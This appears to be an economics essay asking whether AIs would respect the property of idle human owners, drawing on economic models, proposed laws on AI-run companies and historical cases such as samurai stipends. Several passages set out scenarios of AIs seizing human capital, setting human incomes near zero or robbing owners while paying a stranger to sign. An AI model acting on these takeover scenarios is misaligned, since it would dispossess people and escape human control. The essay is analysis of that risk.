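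Growiec and colleagues also consider AIs that manage their own earnings. If these AIs respected human property, the human and AI economies would grow side by side, but the AI economy would grow much faster, and the human share of all capital would shrink towards zero without any theft. This might make owners somewhat safer, because AIs would gain relatively little by taking their property. But on a finite planet, the two economies could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. Growiec and colleagues think sufficiently capable AIs might then take all physical capital and set human incomes as they liked, possibly at zero.

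### Services that people want from people

Some work might stay human because buyers care who does it. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value comes partly from a person's involvement. A concert, a sermon or a visit from a friend might qualify. Imas expects these services to stay scarce because automation could make most other things plentiful but could not make more people.

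Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is as strong as it sounds. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, is always available and never gets tired. Restrepo also asks whether, if an AI could diagnose sick children better than any doctor, parents would turn it down because it lacks "the human touch". On this view, enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, which limits what people can charge. Restrepo still thinks hospitality, live performance and entertainment might stay in human hands, because the economy can grow without automating them.

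Even strong evidence that people pay more for handmade furniture or human teachers would show only that people are useful to each other. Suppose human owners receive 100 a year from their robots and spend 30 of it on human cooks, teachers and musicians. If AIs took the robots, those workers would lose the income they earn from the owners, but losing their services would matter to the AIs only if they enjoyed them too. Whether AIs would miss the owners' own spending is a separate question.

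AIs themselves would have to want human services. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained by humans on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain jobs. That is possible, but nobody knows which jobs those would be or how many people they would need. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares human-only services to horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

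AIs' desire for human services might also protect people but not their property. An AI that loved the violin could confiscate a violinist's shares and go on buying concert tickets. The violinist would then need the money and would probably play more often for less. Medieval merchants could respond to a robbery by trading elsewhere, but someone who has lost everything can't easily refuse work. Services that depend on goodwill, such as friendship or honest advice, are an exception, because a robbed person might refuse to give them or give them badly. If AIs valued human friendship enough, they would have a reason to leave their friends' savings alone.

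### Human data and the example of ants

AIs might also value people as a source of information. Current AIs learned from human writing, and Salib and Goldstein note that training data may be hard to get in some fields. Data that people have already recorded gives them no lasting protection, because anyone with a copy no longer needs them. New human data requires living people, but much of it is useful mainly for predicting or serving people, so it would lose value in an economy that no longer depended on them.

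AIs that were curious about humans would probably not need to study everyone either. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the share of humanity holding an opinion to within about one percentage point. Studying rare languages, genes or ways of life would take many more people, and AIs interested in how a society develops might want to leave whole societies undisturbed. Owning shares would not make someone more useful to any of these studies.

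People who expect AIs to ignore us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue to tiny cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day, so $5 a day might be an attractive wage, and for that the colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. AIs can talk to us, so communication would not be an obstacle to trade.

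Grace's argument shows that weak creatures can still be useful. But it does little to reassure idle owners, because Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, while AIs will probably be able to do everything we can at some point. Humans might still be able to do some things AIs can't for a while after AIs become very powerful, but nobody knows how long. Idle owners would also have a great deal worth taking, whereas Grace notes that we could take almost nothing from ants by force except dirt and a few crumbs.

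Grace's strongest point is that even an unskilled creature can sometimes offer to move out of the way. If ants understood that leaving the kitchen would earn them honey in the garden, they and the people in the house would both gain. Similarly, an AI that wanted a field might pay the human who owned it to leave without a fight. But it would pay no more than eviction would cost, which might be very little for a much stronger AI.

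### How far away this is

Today's economy is a long way from the one in these models. Workers have historically earned most of the income in developed countries, and Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today. In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues wrote that AI's economic effects were still disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, though they also cited a study that found AI development lowers the labour share across European regions.

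Restrepo's figures suggest that the gap in computing power between the world's computers and human brains could shrink quickly. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and an estimate for early 2023 put the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21, equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Growiec and colleagues report that the computing power devoted to leading AI models doubles every six months. If all computing had grown that fast since early 2023, it would now equal about 180,000 to 18 million brains, and at the same rate it would match all 8 billion people in roughly four to eight more years. This comparison is crude because total computing has probably grown more slowly, and an AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

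How suddenly people stopped being useful would also affect owners, because laws and alliances take time to build. Restrepo describes two paths. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, firms automate one task after another as chips become available, and workers move gradually into the remaining tasks. If chips are plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, the change comes as soon as somebody works out how. Workers who had been earning a premium for the last job only they could do would lose that premium at once.

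## Would AIs miss human customers?

Human owners with nothing to sell would still spend their dividends on food, houses, holidays and medicine, and the firms that sell these would lose customers if someone took the dividends away. AIs running the economy might therefore protect human owners for the sake of their spending.

Versions of this idea are much older than modern AI. The union leader Walter Reuther supposedly told Henry Ford that robots do not buy cars, a quip repeated in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, writes in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) that he asks people working on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area who will buy their products after AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and that they have no answer.

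### How firms can ruin their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this worry. Several firms share a market equally, and each decides how many of its workers to replace with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so every firm's sales fall.

In the paper's illustrative example, a worker earns 100 and an AI does the same job for 30, saving the firm 70. The worker recovers 30 from a new job or public support and so loses 70. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry sells 35 less. If ten firms share the market, the one that automates loses only 3.5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches 66.5. Firms acting together would stop when that cost reached 35. If the AI cost 80, a firm would save only 20 per job and would still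 automate, although the industry would lose at least 15 each time.

Firms in this model foresee the damage and cause it anyway. Even if AI firms as a group benefited from having human customers, a firm that seized an idle owner's property would get all of it and bear only a small part of the lost sales.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which supports the world's central banks, described a milder danger in June 2026. In its "demand bottleneck" scenario, automation first speeds up growth. Then income moves from workers, who spend it on goods and services, into more AI investment. Firms expect their market to shrink and stop paying to automate more tasks, and growth falls below its old trend of 2 percent a year.

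Both models are about lost wages. Idle owners would lose income from property, and an economy can do without their spending much more easily.

### Where the owners' money comes from

Suppose AIs produce 100 units a year, and human owners receive 20 of them as rent and dividends, all of which they consume. The table compares these owners with workers who also consume 20 but produce 30 of the 100.

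| Situation | Output | Humans consume | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners live on rent and dividends | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Someone takes their property | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Someone takes it, and the machines that served the owners stand idle | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Workers produce 30 and consume 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Someone drives the workers out | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Driving out the workers leaves everyone else with 10 less a year, while taking the owners' property frees 20 for other uses. Even if nobody found another use for the machines that had served the owners, everyone else would still have the 80 they had before.

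Once owners add nothing to production, spending their dividends isn't a contribution, even though money changes hands. Dividends give them a claim on what others produce, and spending uses up that claim. Suppose a shop gives someone vouchers worth 20 every morning, which the person spends there every afternoon. The shop records sales of 20 a day, but it would keep goods worth 20 a day if it stopped giving out the vouchers. If it paid the person wages instead, it would get a day's work in return.

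cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, makes the same point on the forum LessWrong. Someone with a lot of food could feed it to lions, who would happily provide demand but give little in exchange. This is true of the economy as a whole, but a single restaurant has good reason to value a customer who lives on dividends, because other firms paid the dividends. The shop in the example was handing out its own vouchers.

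### When losing customers does harm

An economy can suffer when people stop buying, even if it could produce as much as before. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment belonging to 10 owners. Then machines take over all the work. The workers have no wages to spend, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the machines make only 200 units a day when they could make 10,000.

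Imas also gives a numerical example for a larger economy, in which workers receive 60 percent of all income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. If automation cut the workers' share to 5 percent and prices fell by 30 percent, real output would drop by nearly 48 percent. This result depends on the owners not investing their savings. If those savings paid for new machines, output might not fall, so Imas adds a version in which interest rates cannot fall far enough to make the extra investment worthwhile. To keep output steady, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to over 50 percent.

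Imas thinks a real contraction is unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably respond. Even if one happened, it would not protect idle owners. The island is poor because its income goes to people who don't want to spend it. If a government or a group of AIs took that income and spent it on power stations, the idle machines would have work again. Imas's remedy is a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, so that the money goes to people who would spend it.

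Seizing the owners' property suddenly could do more damage. A dairy farm or a hip-replacement factory is of little use to an AI, and its owners may owe money to banks and suppliers that never dealt with a human customer. Suppose the machines serving people stood idle for three years while firms rebuilt them, and unpaid debts cost the rest of the economy another 10 a year during that time. Everyone else would have 70 a year for three years instead of 80, and 100 a year after that. Those who seized the property would profit at any discount rate below about 44 percent.

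At the 100 percent returns in Trammell and Patel's example, the taker would gain more by leaving the owners alone. But an economy growing that fast could probably rebuild its factories in much less than three years. A patient government could also avoid most of the shock by raising a tax on dividends a little each year, as the old machines wore out.

### Other buyers

Whoever took the owners' property would presumably want it for something, and could spend the income in the owners' place. A government might want missiles, for example, and AIs might want more computing power.

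Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment. Korinek (2018) treats them alike in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. Both use part of what the economy produces to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek says in an article from the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." In this model, total output is the sum of what people use and what machines use. Machines could use all of it, so Korinek concludes that an economy consisting only of machines is feasible. The model doesn't require the machines to be conscious or to enjoy what they use.

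In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) describes how AIs might earn digital currency by working for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and processing power to do their jobs better. cousin_it imagines AI companies that own land, trade with each other and reinvest all their earnings in growth. People living among them would be like small animals offering a factory owner twigs for the local water, which the factory could use to make goods that other companies would pay far more for.

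A state could also keep money circulating. In Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the government buys missiles, and its payments pass from the manufacturer to smelters, mines and transport companies, all run by AIs that trade with each other. The government then taxes these transactions and pays welfare to people without jobs. The welfare lets people keep buying things, but the economy would run without their purchases.

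Firms already buy a lot from each other for AI. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, report that AI investment accounts for a substantial share of economic growth. According to the BIS, the five largest companies building AI data centres were due to spend over a trillion dollars on AI from 2025 through 2026. Some of this money returns to the firms that spent it, as when chip makers buy stakes in AI companies that have promised to buy chips. But investors expect paying customers eventually, and most of those customers now are people or firms that serve people. Demand for machines can grow very large, but the boom doesn't show that it could last without human buyers.

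*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* offers some evidence that an AI economy couldn't keep growing without human consumption. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods when investment and government spending drove rapid growth, and all of these periods ended. But people did the work in those countries, and they wanted to live better. AIs that wanted growth for its own sake would not face that pressure to consume more, and the paper concludes that human consumption is not essential.

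The BIS scenario depends on the same question. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, warns that rising investment could leave AI innovation with too little return from a shrinking consumer market. That would happen if inventors earned their money mainly from consumers. If AI firms were the main buyers of better chips, the chips' inventor would lose little from having fewer human customers. The BIS says nobody yet knows how much AI profits depend on consumer demand.

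Production could also shift away from human customers without anyone deciding it should. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some faulty machines multiply faster than working ones, and when buyers can't reliably tell the two apart, market prices stop directing resources to where they are most valuable.

### The firms that serve people

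Even if the economy as a whole could do without human customers, some firms and AIs would lose business without them. These might include farms, hospitals, builders, film studios and the AI agents that shop on people's behalf. In the example, they would sell 20 of the 100 units that the economy produces. This minority might care more about keeping human customers than most other firms would care about getting rid of them.

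How much more they cared would depend on how rich people were. If human owners consumed 20 of the 100 units, taking their property could raise everyone else's income by a quarter, from 80 to 100. If they consumed 1, the gain would be only about 1 percent, and most firms would gain too little to bother. A hospital that treated only people would still lose all its patients. But it would have few allies, and a single strong taker who kept the whole unit would not need the other firms' help.

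Firms that serve humans would have to organise, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think is difficult for firms trying to protect demand. If four firms out of ten agree to automate less, they take account of only 40 percent of the lost sales. Each also gains by breaking the agreement, and none can easily check how much the others automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a tax on automation, because the authorities can force every firm to pay it. Firms that serve humans could also lobby for laws protecting their customers, which would bind their rivals too. But they would need a government or other authority willing to pass such laws and strong enough to enforce them.

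It might be cheap for a taker to buy off the firms that serve humans. If those firms would earn 4 a year less by switching to AI customers, the taker could pay them 5 a year out of the owners' 20 and keep 15. Philip III did something similar when he gave Valencia's landlords the land of the Moriscos he was expelling. The compensation would shrink as switching became easier. A human surgeon who lost every patient would lose the value of decades of training, but an AI surgeon might learn a new job in an afternoon, so its main loss would be the operating theatre.

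The firms also benefit from people's spending, and a restaurant earns as much from a meal bought with a public pension as from the same meal bought with dividends. So these firms would have reason to oppose a government that left people with nothing, but much less reason to oppose one that took everyone's shares and paid the former owners an allowance. Supermarkets might even gain if the government divided a billionaire's fortune among a million people, while yacht builders would lose. The firms' lobbying could help keep people fed and housed, but it would do little to protect large fortunes.

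It would have the most influence early on, while most firms still sell to people, directly or through other firms. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and join the workforce in 2030, and they soon do most of the producing and buying. Stock markets come to consist mainly of industries in which robots serve robots. People also become a minority of voters, so a hospital asking politicians to protect its human patients could no longer offer many votes in return.

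## Would AIs need human owners for legitimacy?

Human owners who do no work, and whose spending nobody needs, could still provide legitimacy by signing documents. An authority or a title is legitimate when others accept it as rightful, and people who accept a title mostly respect it without being forced to. If AIs, or a state that ran on AIs, needed human names to make their control of property look rightful, they would lose something by robbing the people with those names.

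Legitimacy reduces the force an owner needs to protect property, so it is worth less when force is cheaper. Suppose a company runs 1,000 warehouses and pays each guard 50,000 a year. Each warehouse needs one guard if the neighbours think the company owns it, but ten if they think the company stole it. The neighbours' acceptance then saves the company 450 million a year. If robot guards cost only 1,000 a year each, it saves 9 million.

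Guards can't force outsiders to trade, however. Suppose an AI manages a human's factory, which earns 100 a year. If the AI seized the factory, foreign customers and banks might refuse to handle stolen goods, and its earnings might fall to 80. The AI would then do better to leave the owner alone as long as the dividend was below 20, but it would still gain by robbing an owner who insisted on the full 100. If outsiders check only that some human has signed, the owner has even less protection, because the AI could rob the owner, pay a stranger 1 to sign and keep 99.

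### What a human name can do

An AI cannot legally own anything today. AI systems are the property of the companies that make them and have no legal rights or duties, as Salib and Goldstein point out. An AI therefore needs a person or a company to hold land or sue a supplier on its behalf.

Humans can also supply an unbroken chain of title, which assures a buyer of land that each owner acquired it lawfully from the one before. A thief usually can't pass on a good title, so an AI that seized a field might have trouble selling it or borrowing against it. A sale signed by the last human owner would solve the problem, but the owner would have to sign only once, and after that the AI would no longer need them.

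Courts overlook old breaks in the chain of ownership. In many places, someone who openly occupies land for long enough, often ten to twenty years, becomes its lawful owner. The people who took the land may also control the courts. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court refused to recognise titles that private buyers had obtained directly from Native Americans. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote, "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny."

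Finally, humans can give consent that other people or states recognise. Foreign governments may treat a new ruler differently if the inhabitants agreed to the change. This consent matters more to a ruler the more harm those governments could do, for example through sanctions or war.

### What the law requires now

Delaware is the legal home of more than two thirds of the 500 largest American companies. Its corporations must have human directors, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). The rules for limited liability companies are looser. According to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. But Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, has said that an AI probably could not set up a limited liability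 company because of the "human touches" in the process, the magazine Government Technology reports.

In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's lower house passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). A Missouri bill would stop AIs from holding title to any property, including land and digital assets, or serving as a company's officer, director or manager (Didonna, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, 2026).

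The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would allow a company to have an AI as its legal manager. The company could hold and sell property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would need a single "member", either a living person or an ordinary Delaware business, but not another AI company. The member would put up enough capital, sign official filings under penalty of perjury, name a living human as representative and receive the profits. The scheme would be a supervised 30-month trial.

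Delaware's bill to let AI run companies had not reached the legislature by 19 November 2026 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked the governor for documents about it (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The bill's two public advocates are the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026).

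Delaware's draft is fairly good evidence that AIs would need human owners for legitimacy. Lawmakers designing a company for an AI to run still put a human owner above it, and they gave that owner the profits, not just a signing fee. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar company, the "A-corp". AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it so that courts could trace any harm to a person.

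In an A-corp, though, the law would recognise only actions that carried a secure digital certificate, and the owner would give that certificate to an AI manager. The manager could then make contracts or dispose of the company's assets. Unless the owner could take the certificate back, a dishonest manager could give those assets away, and every court would accept the transfer.

Governments also create legal persons and can change the rules for them. Argentina's government wants to do this to attract AI businesses. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* reports that the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced a plan to let non-human agents form companies, which existing law does not allow. The resulting bill covers companies that operate through AI agents without employees and would require them to put "Automated" in their names, according to Marval's *Draft Bill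 to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

A Senate committee took the bill up again in August 2026 (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), and it was still pending in late September. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void, but it may change less than they fear. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, said in Perfil's *Propongo darle personería jurídica a la IA para regularla* (2026) that the press had exaggerated what the bill contained.

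If one country let AIs own companies with no human behind them, AIs elsewhere might not need human owners either, since courts usually recognise companies formed abroad. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite the same possibility in arguing for Delaware's scheme, because they expect AI businesses to move offshore if the United States does not accommodate them. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against any personhood for AI and recommend keeping natural persons in control. Their rule would preserve a role for human owners as long as enough governments adopted it and could enforce it. Giving AIs property and contract rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would end that role.

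### Rulers kept for their names

Powerful people have often kept a powerless ruler because others still believed in the title. Warriors governed Japan for most of the period from 1192, when Minamoto no Yoritomo became shogun, until 1868, while emperors without armies reigned in Kyoto. The emperor gave each shogun his title, which ranked him above the other warlords without another battle. A shogun could also ask the court to declare a rebel an enemy of the court. A shogun who seized the throne would probably have given the other lords a reason to unite against him.

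The emperors were in about the best position a weak party could hope for, since every new shogun needed an appointment that only the imperial family could give. They still did badly as owners. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, local warriors took over most of the estates that supported the court. When Emperor Go-Tsuchimikado died in 1500, the court could not afford a funeral for about six weeks, and his successor waited 21 years for an enthronement ceremony.

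The Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in 1603, were more generous. By the early eighteenth century, they had given the emperor's household land that yielded about 30,000 *koku* of rice a year, enough to feed roughly 30,000 people. Their own land yielded about 4 million *koku*. They also restricted the emperors closely, because a rival could use the imperial name too. In January 1868, lords from western Japan fought the shogun's larger army near Kyoto under an imperial banner. Some of the shogun's allies changed sides, and his government fell within months.

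The Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad, who claimed to lead all Muslims, show how little a title can protect its holder. In 945 the Buyids, a military family from northern Iran, captured the city. The Buyids were Shi'i and did not consider the Abbasids the rightful caliphs, but many of their subjects and neighbours were Sunnis who did. The Buyids therefore kept a caliph, who gave them titles and certificates of appointment.

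The Buyids needed a caliph whom the public revered but their army did not. According to the later historian Ibn al-Athir, the first Buyid ruler of Baghdad thought of replacing the Abbasids with a descendant of Ali, whom Shi'is would have regarded as the true caliph. An adviser talked him out of it, warning that his soldiers would kill an Abbasid if he told them to, but would kill him if a caliph they believed in ordered it.

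Within weeks of entering Baghdad, the Buyids deposed and blinded the caliph who had received them and replaced him with his cousin. In 991 another Buyid ruler, short of money for his troops, deposed the caliph al-Ta'i and took his treasure. Al-Ta'i also had a cousin with an equally good claim, so the ruler got the money and still had a caliph. Such open coercion did have a drawback, because the Samanids, who ruled further east, refused for about a decade to recognise the first caliph the Buyids installed.

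### India's princes

Before 1947, princes ruled more than 500 states covering about two fifths of the land in Britain's Indian empire. Britain's authority over them ended when it left, and each prince could legally join India, join Pakistan or try for independence. The new Indian government wanted the princes to sign documents of accession, and nearly all those whose states lay within its borders did so in 1947. Over the next few years they gave up their remaining powers. In return the government promised them yearly tax-free payments called privy purses, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed.

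India could also use force. The ruler of Hyderabad refused to join, and the Indian army took the state in five days in September 1948. But invading hundreds of states would have been expensive, and foreign governments took a ruler's signature seriously. When India took its dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir to the United Nations in January 1948, its case rested on the accession that Kashmir's maharaja, Hari Singh, had signed. Vallabhbhai Patel, the home minister, told the assembly writing the constitution that the princes' privy purses were a small price for a bloodless revolution.

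Twenty years later, the princes' signatures were no longer needed. The purses cost a small fraction of 1 percent of the central government's revenue, but Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, wanted to abolish them. Several princes had backed her opponents, and the purses were an obvious symbol of privilege in a poor country. In 1970 a constitutional amendment to end them failed in the upper house by less than one vote. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this. Gandhi won a large majority in the election of March 1971, and in December Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the purses.

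Unlike the merchants, who traded every year, the princes had supplied everything in advance, so the government lost no further service when it stopped paying them. Voters might have turned against inherited privilege anyway, but Parliament would surely have hesitated to end the payments if the princes had been due to renew their accessions every ten years. Indian governments went on citing Hari Singh's signature on Kashmir's accession after he left the state in 1949, and after he died in 1961.

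Parliament also had legitimacy of its own by 1971. Courts, foreign governments and most citizens accepted that an elected majority could change the constitution, so Parliament didn't need the princes' consent to stop paying them. Idle owners would be in a similar position if an elected government passed a law to take their shares.

The princes were not ruined, since they had received more than twenty years of payments and most kept palaces and other private property, subject to the same taxes and land reforms as other people. Their treaty rights delayed the loss, because the Supreme Court protected the purses when the president tried to abolish them on his own. But the court was enforcing the constitution as it stood, and a government with enough seats in parliament could amend it.

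### How few people could do it

Companies need more people to sign for them than the one emperor Japan needed at a time, or the one caliph Baghdad needed, but perhaps not many more. A 1998 review for the British government estimated that the 600 or so residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships. Three of them held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Quinn puts the number of businesses registered in Delaware at nearly 2.3 million. If each needed one human, and each human could serve 3,000 businesses, fewer than 800 people would be enough.

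Competition would also keep human owners' pay low. Almost any adult can sign a form, so AIs could choose whoever asked for least. Delaware's draft is stricter, because the member must provide capital and takes the profits. But a member who borrowed the capital from an AI's backers and privately agreed to spend the profits as the AI wished would be an owner only on paper. Officials might catch some of these arrangements, as tax authorities now catch some people who hide wealth behind nominees.

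Ordinary owners would be safer if outsiders cared who the rightful owner was and not just whether a human had signed. Every shareholder's consent would then matter separately, and an AI could not rob an owner and have another human sign instead. Outsiders would also have to find out about the robbery and be able to punish it. Human governments could punish it today by freezing bank accounts, blocking exports or sending police. But as long as owners depend on governments for this, they are not protected from a government that wants to seize the property itself.

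If AIs became much stronger than any human government, only other AIs could punish an AI that stole from humans. They might refuse to deal with the thief because their training on human law had taught them to respect human property titles, or because they feared losing their own property next. Small shareholders could then be as safe as billionaires. But nobody has shown that AIs would respect these titles when they had a lot to gain by ignoring them, and AIs that did might also accept a new law that transferred the titles.

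Elections are the only source of legitimacy that requires large numbers of people. Voters must renew their consent every few years, and no small group can do it for them. A state that cared about its reputation as a democracy would therefore have a lasting reason to treat its citizens tolerably. But this would protect them as voters rather than as owners, and a majority with few shares might vote to take everyone else's. Rulers can also fake consent easily. The Soviet state, which had already taken the land and the factories, regularly reported that its official candidates had won more than 99 percent of the vote.

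## How have owners who did no work fared?

Idle human owners would be more like people who have lived on stipends, royalties, pensions or rent than like medieval merchants, who could take their trade elsewhere. These people had claims on what others produced but little to withhold if the payments stopped, as when India ended its princes' yearly payments in 1971. Some lost most of their income within a decade, and others have lived comfortably for generations.

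### Japan's samurai

Until 1868 Japan's lords paid stipends, mostly in rice, to their samurai, who were warriors by birth. The country had been at peace for over two centuries, and many samurai worked as officials, but a son inherited his father's stipend whether or not there was a post for him. Samurai made up 5 or 6 percent of some 30 million people, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*.

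The samurai who overthrew the shogun in 1868 formed a government that abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and took over paying the samurai's stipends. By 1876 the stipends consumed about a third of its revenue, and the government had another source of soldiers. The Council of State's *Military Conscription Ordinance of 1872* required every man to register for service at twenty, whatever his class, and described the samurai as warriors who had "lived without labor for generations".

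The government cut the stipends in stages, which Nakamura reconstructs in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*. By January 1870 the shogun's own retainers, who had been on the losing side of the civil war, had lost about 82 percent of their stipends. In December 1873 the government offered to buy out small stipends for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, and it extended the offer to everyone a year later. Nearly 95,000 people accepted. Many spent the money on living costs and were soon destitute. In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory for everyone else, on these terms:

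| Old income a year | People | Bonds received, in years of old income | Interest on the bonds | Interest as a share of old income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 46–74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 88–98% |
| Stipends that holders could already sell | 35,304 | 10 | 10% | about 100% |

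The bonds came to 174.6 million yen, close to three times the government's working budget. Earlier cuts had already shrunk the poorest samurai's stipends, so the bonds were less generous to them than the terms suggest. The average bond in the largest group paid 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen. Nakamura calculates that interest on everything the samurai and lords together received came to about 42 percent of the stipends' 1869 value, and calls the exchange close to cancellation without compensation.

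Most samurai then lost the bonds as well, though nobody seized them. The fixed payments didn't cover their bills, so they sold the bonds to make up the difference. Inflation after 1877 had also pushed down the bonds' price. By 1882–83, samurai held less than 18 percent of the original issue in the prefectures with records.

The top of the class did much better. About 67 former lords received more than 100,000 yen each and remained among the richest people in Japan. The lords had given up their domains without a fight, and the government had been generous to them in return. Iwakura Tomomi, a court noble and senior minister, also helped them pool their bonds in a bank that lent 15 million yen to the finance ministry and paid dividends of 10 to 12 percent.

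### Who could make trouble

The government dealt with its other creditors according to how much trouble they could cause. The domains had owed about 74 million yen to Japanese lenders. The government cancelled more than half of this debt and paid most of the rest in bonds that soon traded far below face value. Lenders lost about 80 percent on average, and many of the big moneylenders of Osaka went bankrupt. But the government let domains repay 3.7 million yen to farmers, because unpaid farmers might have taken up arms, and it repaid foreign lenders in cash. Farmers rioted over a new land tax in late 1876, and early in 1877 the government cut the tax from 3 percent of the land's value to 2.5 percent. Farmers also paid most of the taxes, so we can't tell from their case whether the government treated them better because they were useful or because they could riot.

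Samurai could also fight. A series of revolts began in 1874, and three broke out in the autumn of 1876, within three months of the compulsory exchange. The largest, the Satsuma Rebellion, started in Kagoshima in early 1877 under Saigō Takamori, a hero of the 1868 revolution. Money was only one motive. Some rebels wanted their old privileges back or an invasion of Korea, according to the National Diet Library's *Satsuma Rebellion*.

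Saigō's army never had more than about 22,000 men, and the government sent about 65,000. Conscripts made up two thirds of the garrison at Kumamoto, which held out through a fifty-day siege. By September 18,000 rebels had been killed or wounded, and Saigō was dead. These figures come from the military history site Weapons and Warfare, which also reports that most of the government's soldiers were former samurai. Samurai who had found work as soldiers and policemen helped defeat the rebels, who had not found such work.

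In *Opposition movements in early Meiji, 1868–1885*, Vlastos (2008) remarks that the new government seemed to defeat its opponents or win them over easily. But the war cost 42 million yen, or 80 percent of a year's budget, while the compulsory exchange saved about 6 million yen in its first year. If the exchange had been the only cause of the rebellion, its savings at that rate would have taken about seven years to cover the cost of the war.

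The threat of revolt may have won Kagoshima's samurai better terms. Bonds paying 10 percent replaced the old income in full, and 92 percent of these bonds went to Kagoshima. The government may have been trying to prevent unrest there, or it may only have recognised that stipends people could sell were worth more. The worst revolt still broke out in Kagoshima.

Some samurai thought they had no right to their stipends. Abei Iwane, a former official from a defeated domain, complained to his governor in 1874 that officials would not let him give his up. He argued that anyone who took "an unearned income for even one day" deprived someone else of a day's labour. Sakeda and Akita estimate that 10 to 20 percent of local samurai were willing to give up their stipends. Most of the ministers who abolished the stipends had been samurai themselves, so they had more sympathy for the class than AIs would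 have for human shareholders, and also more authority to end its privileges.

### The Osage and their oil

In 1906 the US Congress divided the Osage reservation in Oklahoma among the 2,229 members of the tribe. Chief James Bigheart had insisted that the tribe keep shared ownership of the oil and gas under the land. Each member received a headright, an equal share of the oil and gas income, which passed to their heirs. Income per person rose from $221 in 1915 to $12,400 in 1923, or very roughly $200,000 in today's money, according to the website Famous Trials.

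Oil companies drilled the wells and would have pumped the same oil whoever received the royalties. The Osage were useful to their neighbours mainly as customers who bought cars, houses and medical care, and whole towns depended on the oil money. But the neighbours soon found ways to get the money without earning it. Storekeepers charged some Osage three or four times the normal price. Nobody checked the medical bills, and between 1926 and 1930 about a thousand Osage paid $2.3 million for them.

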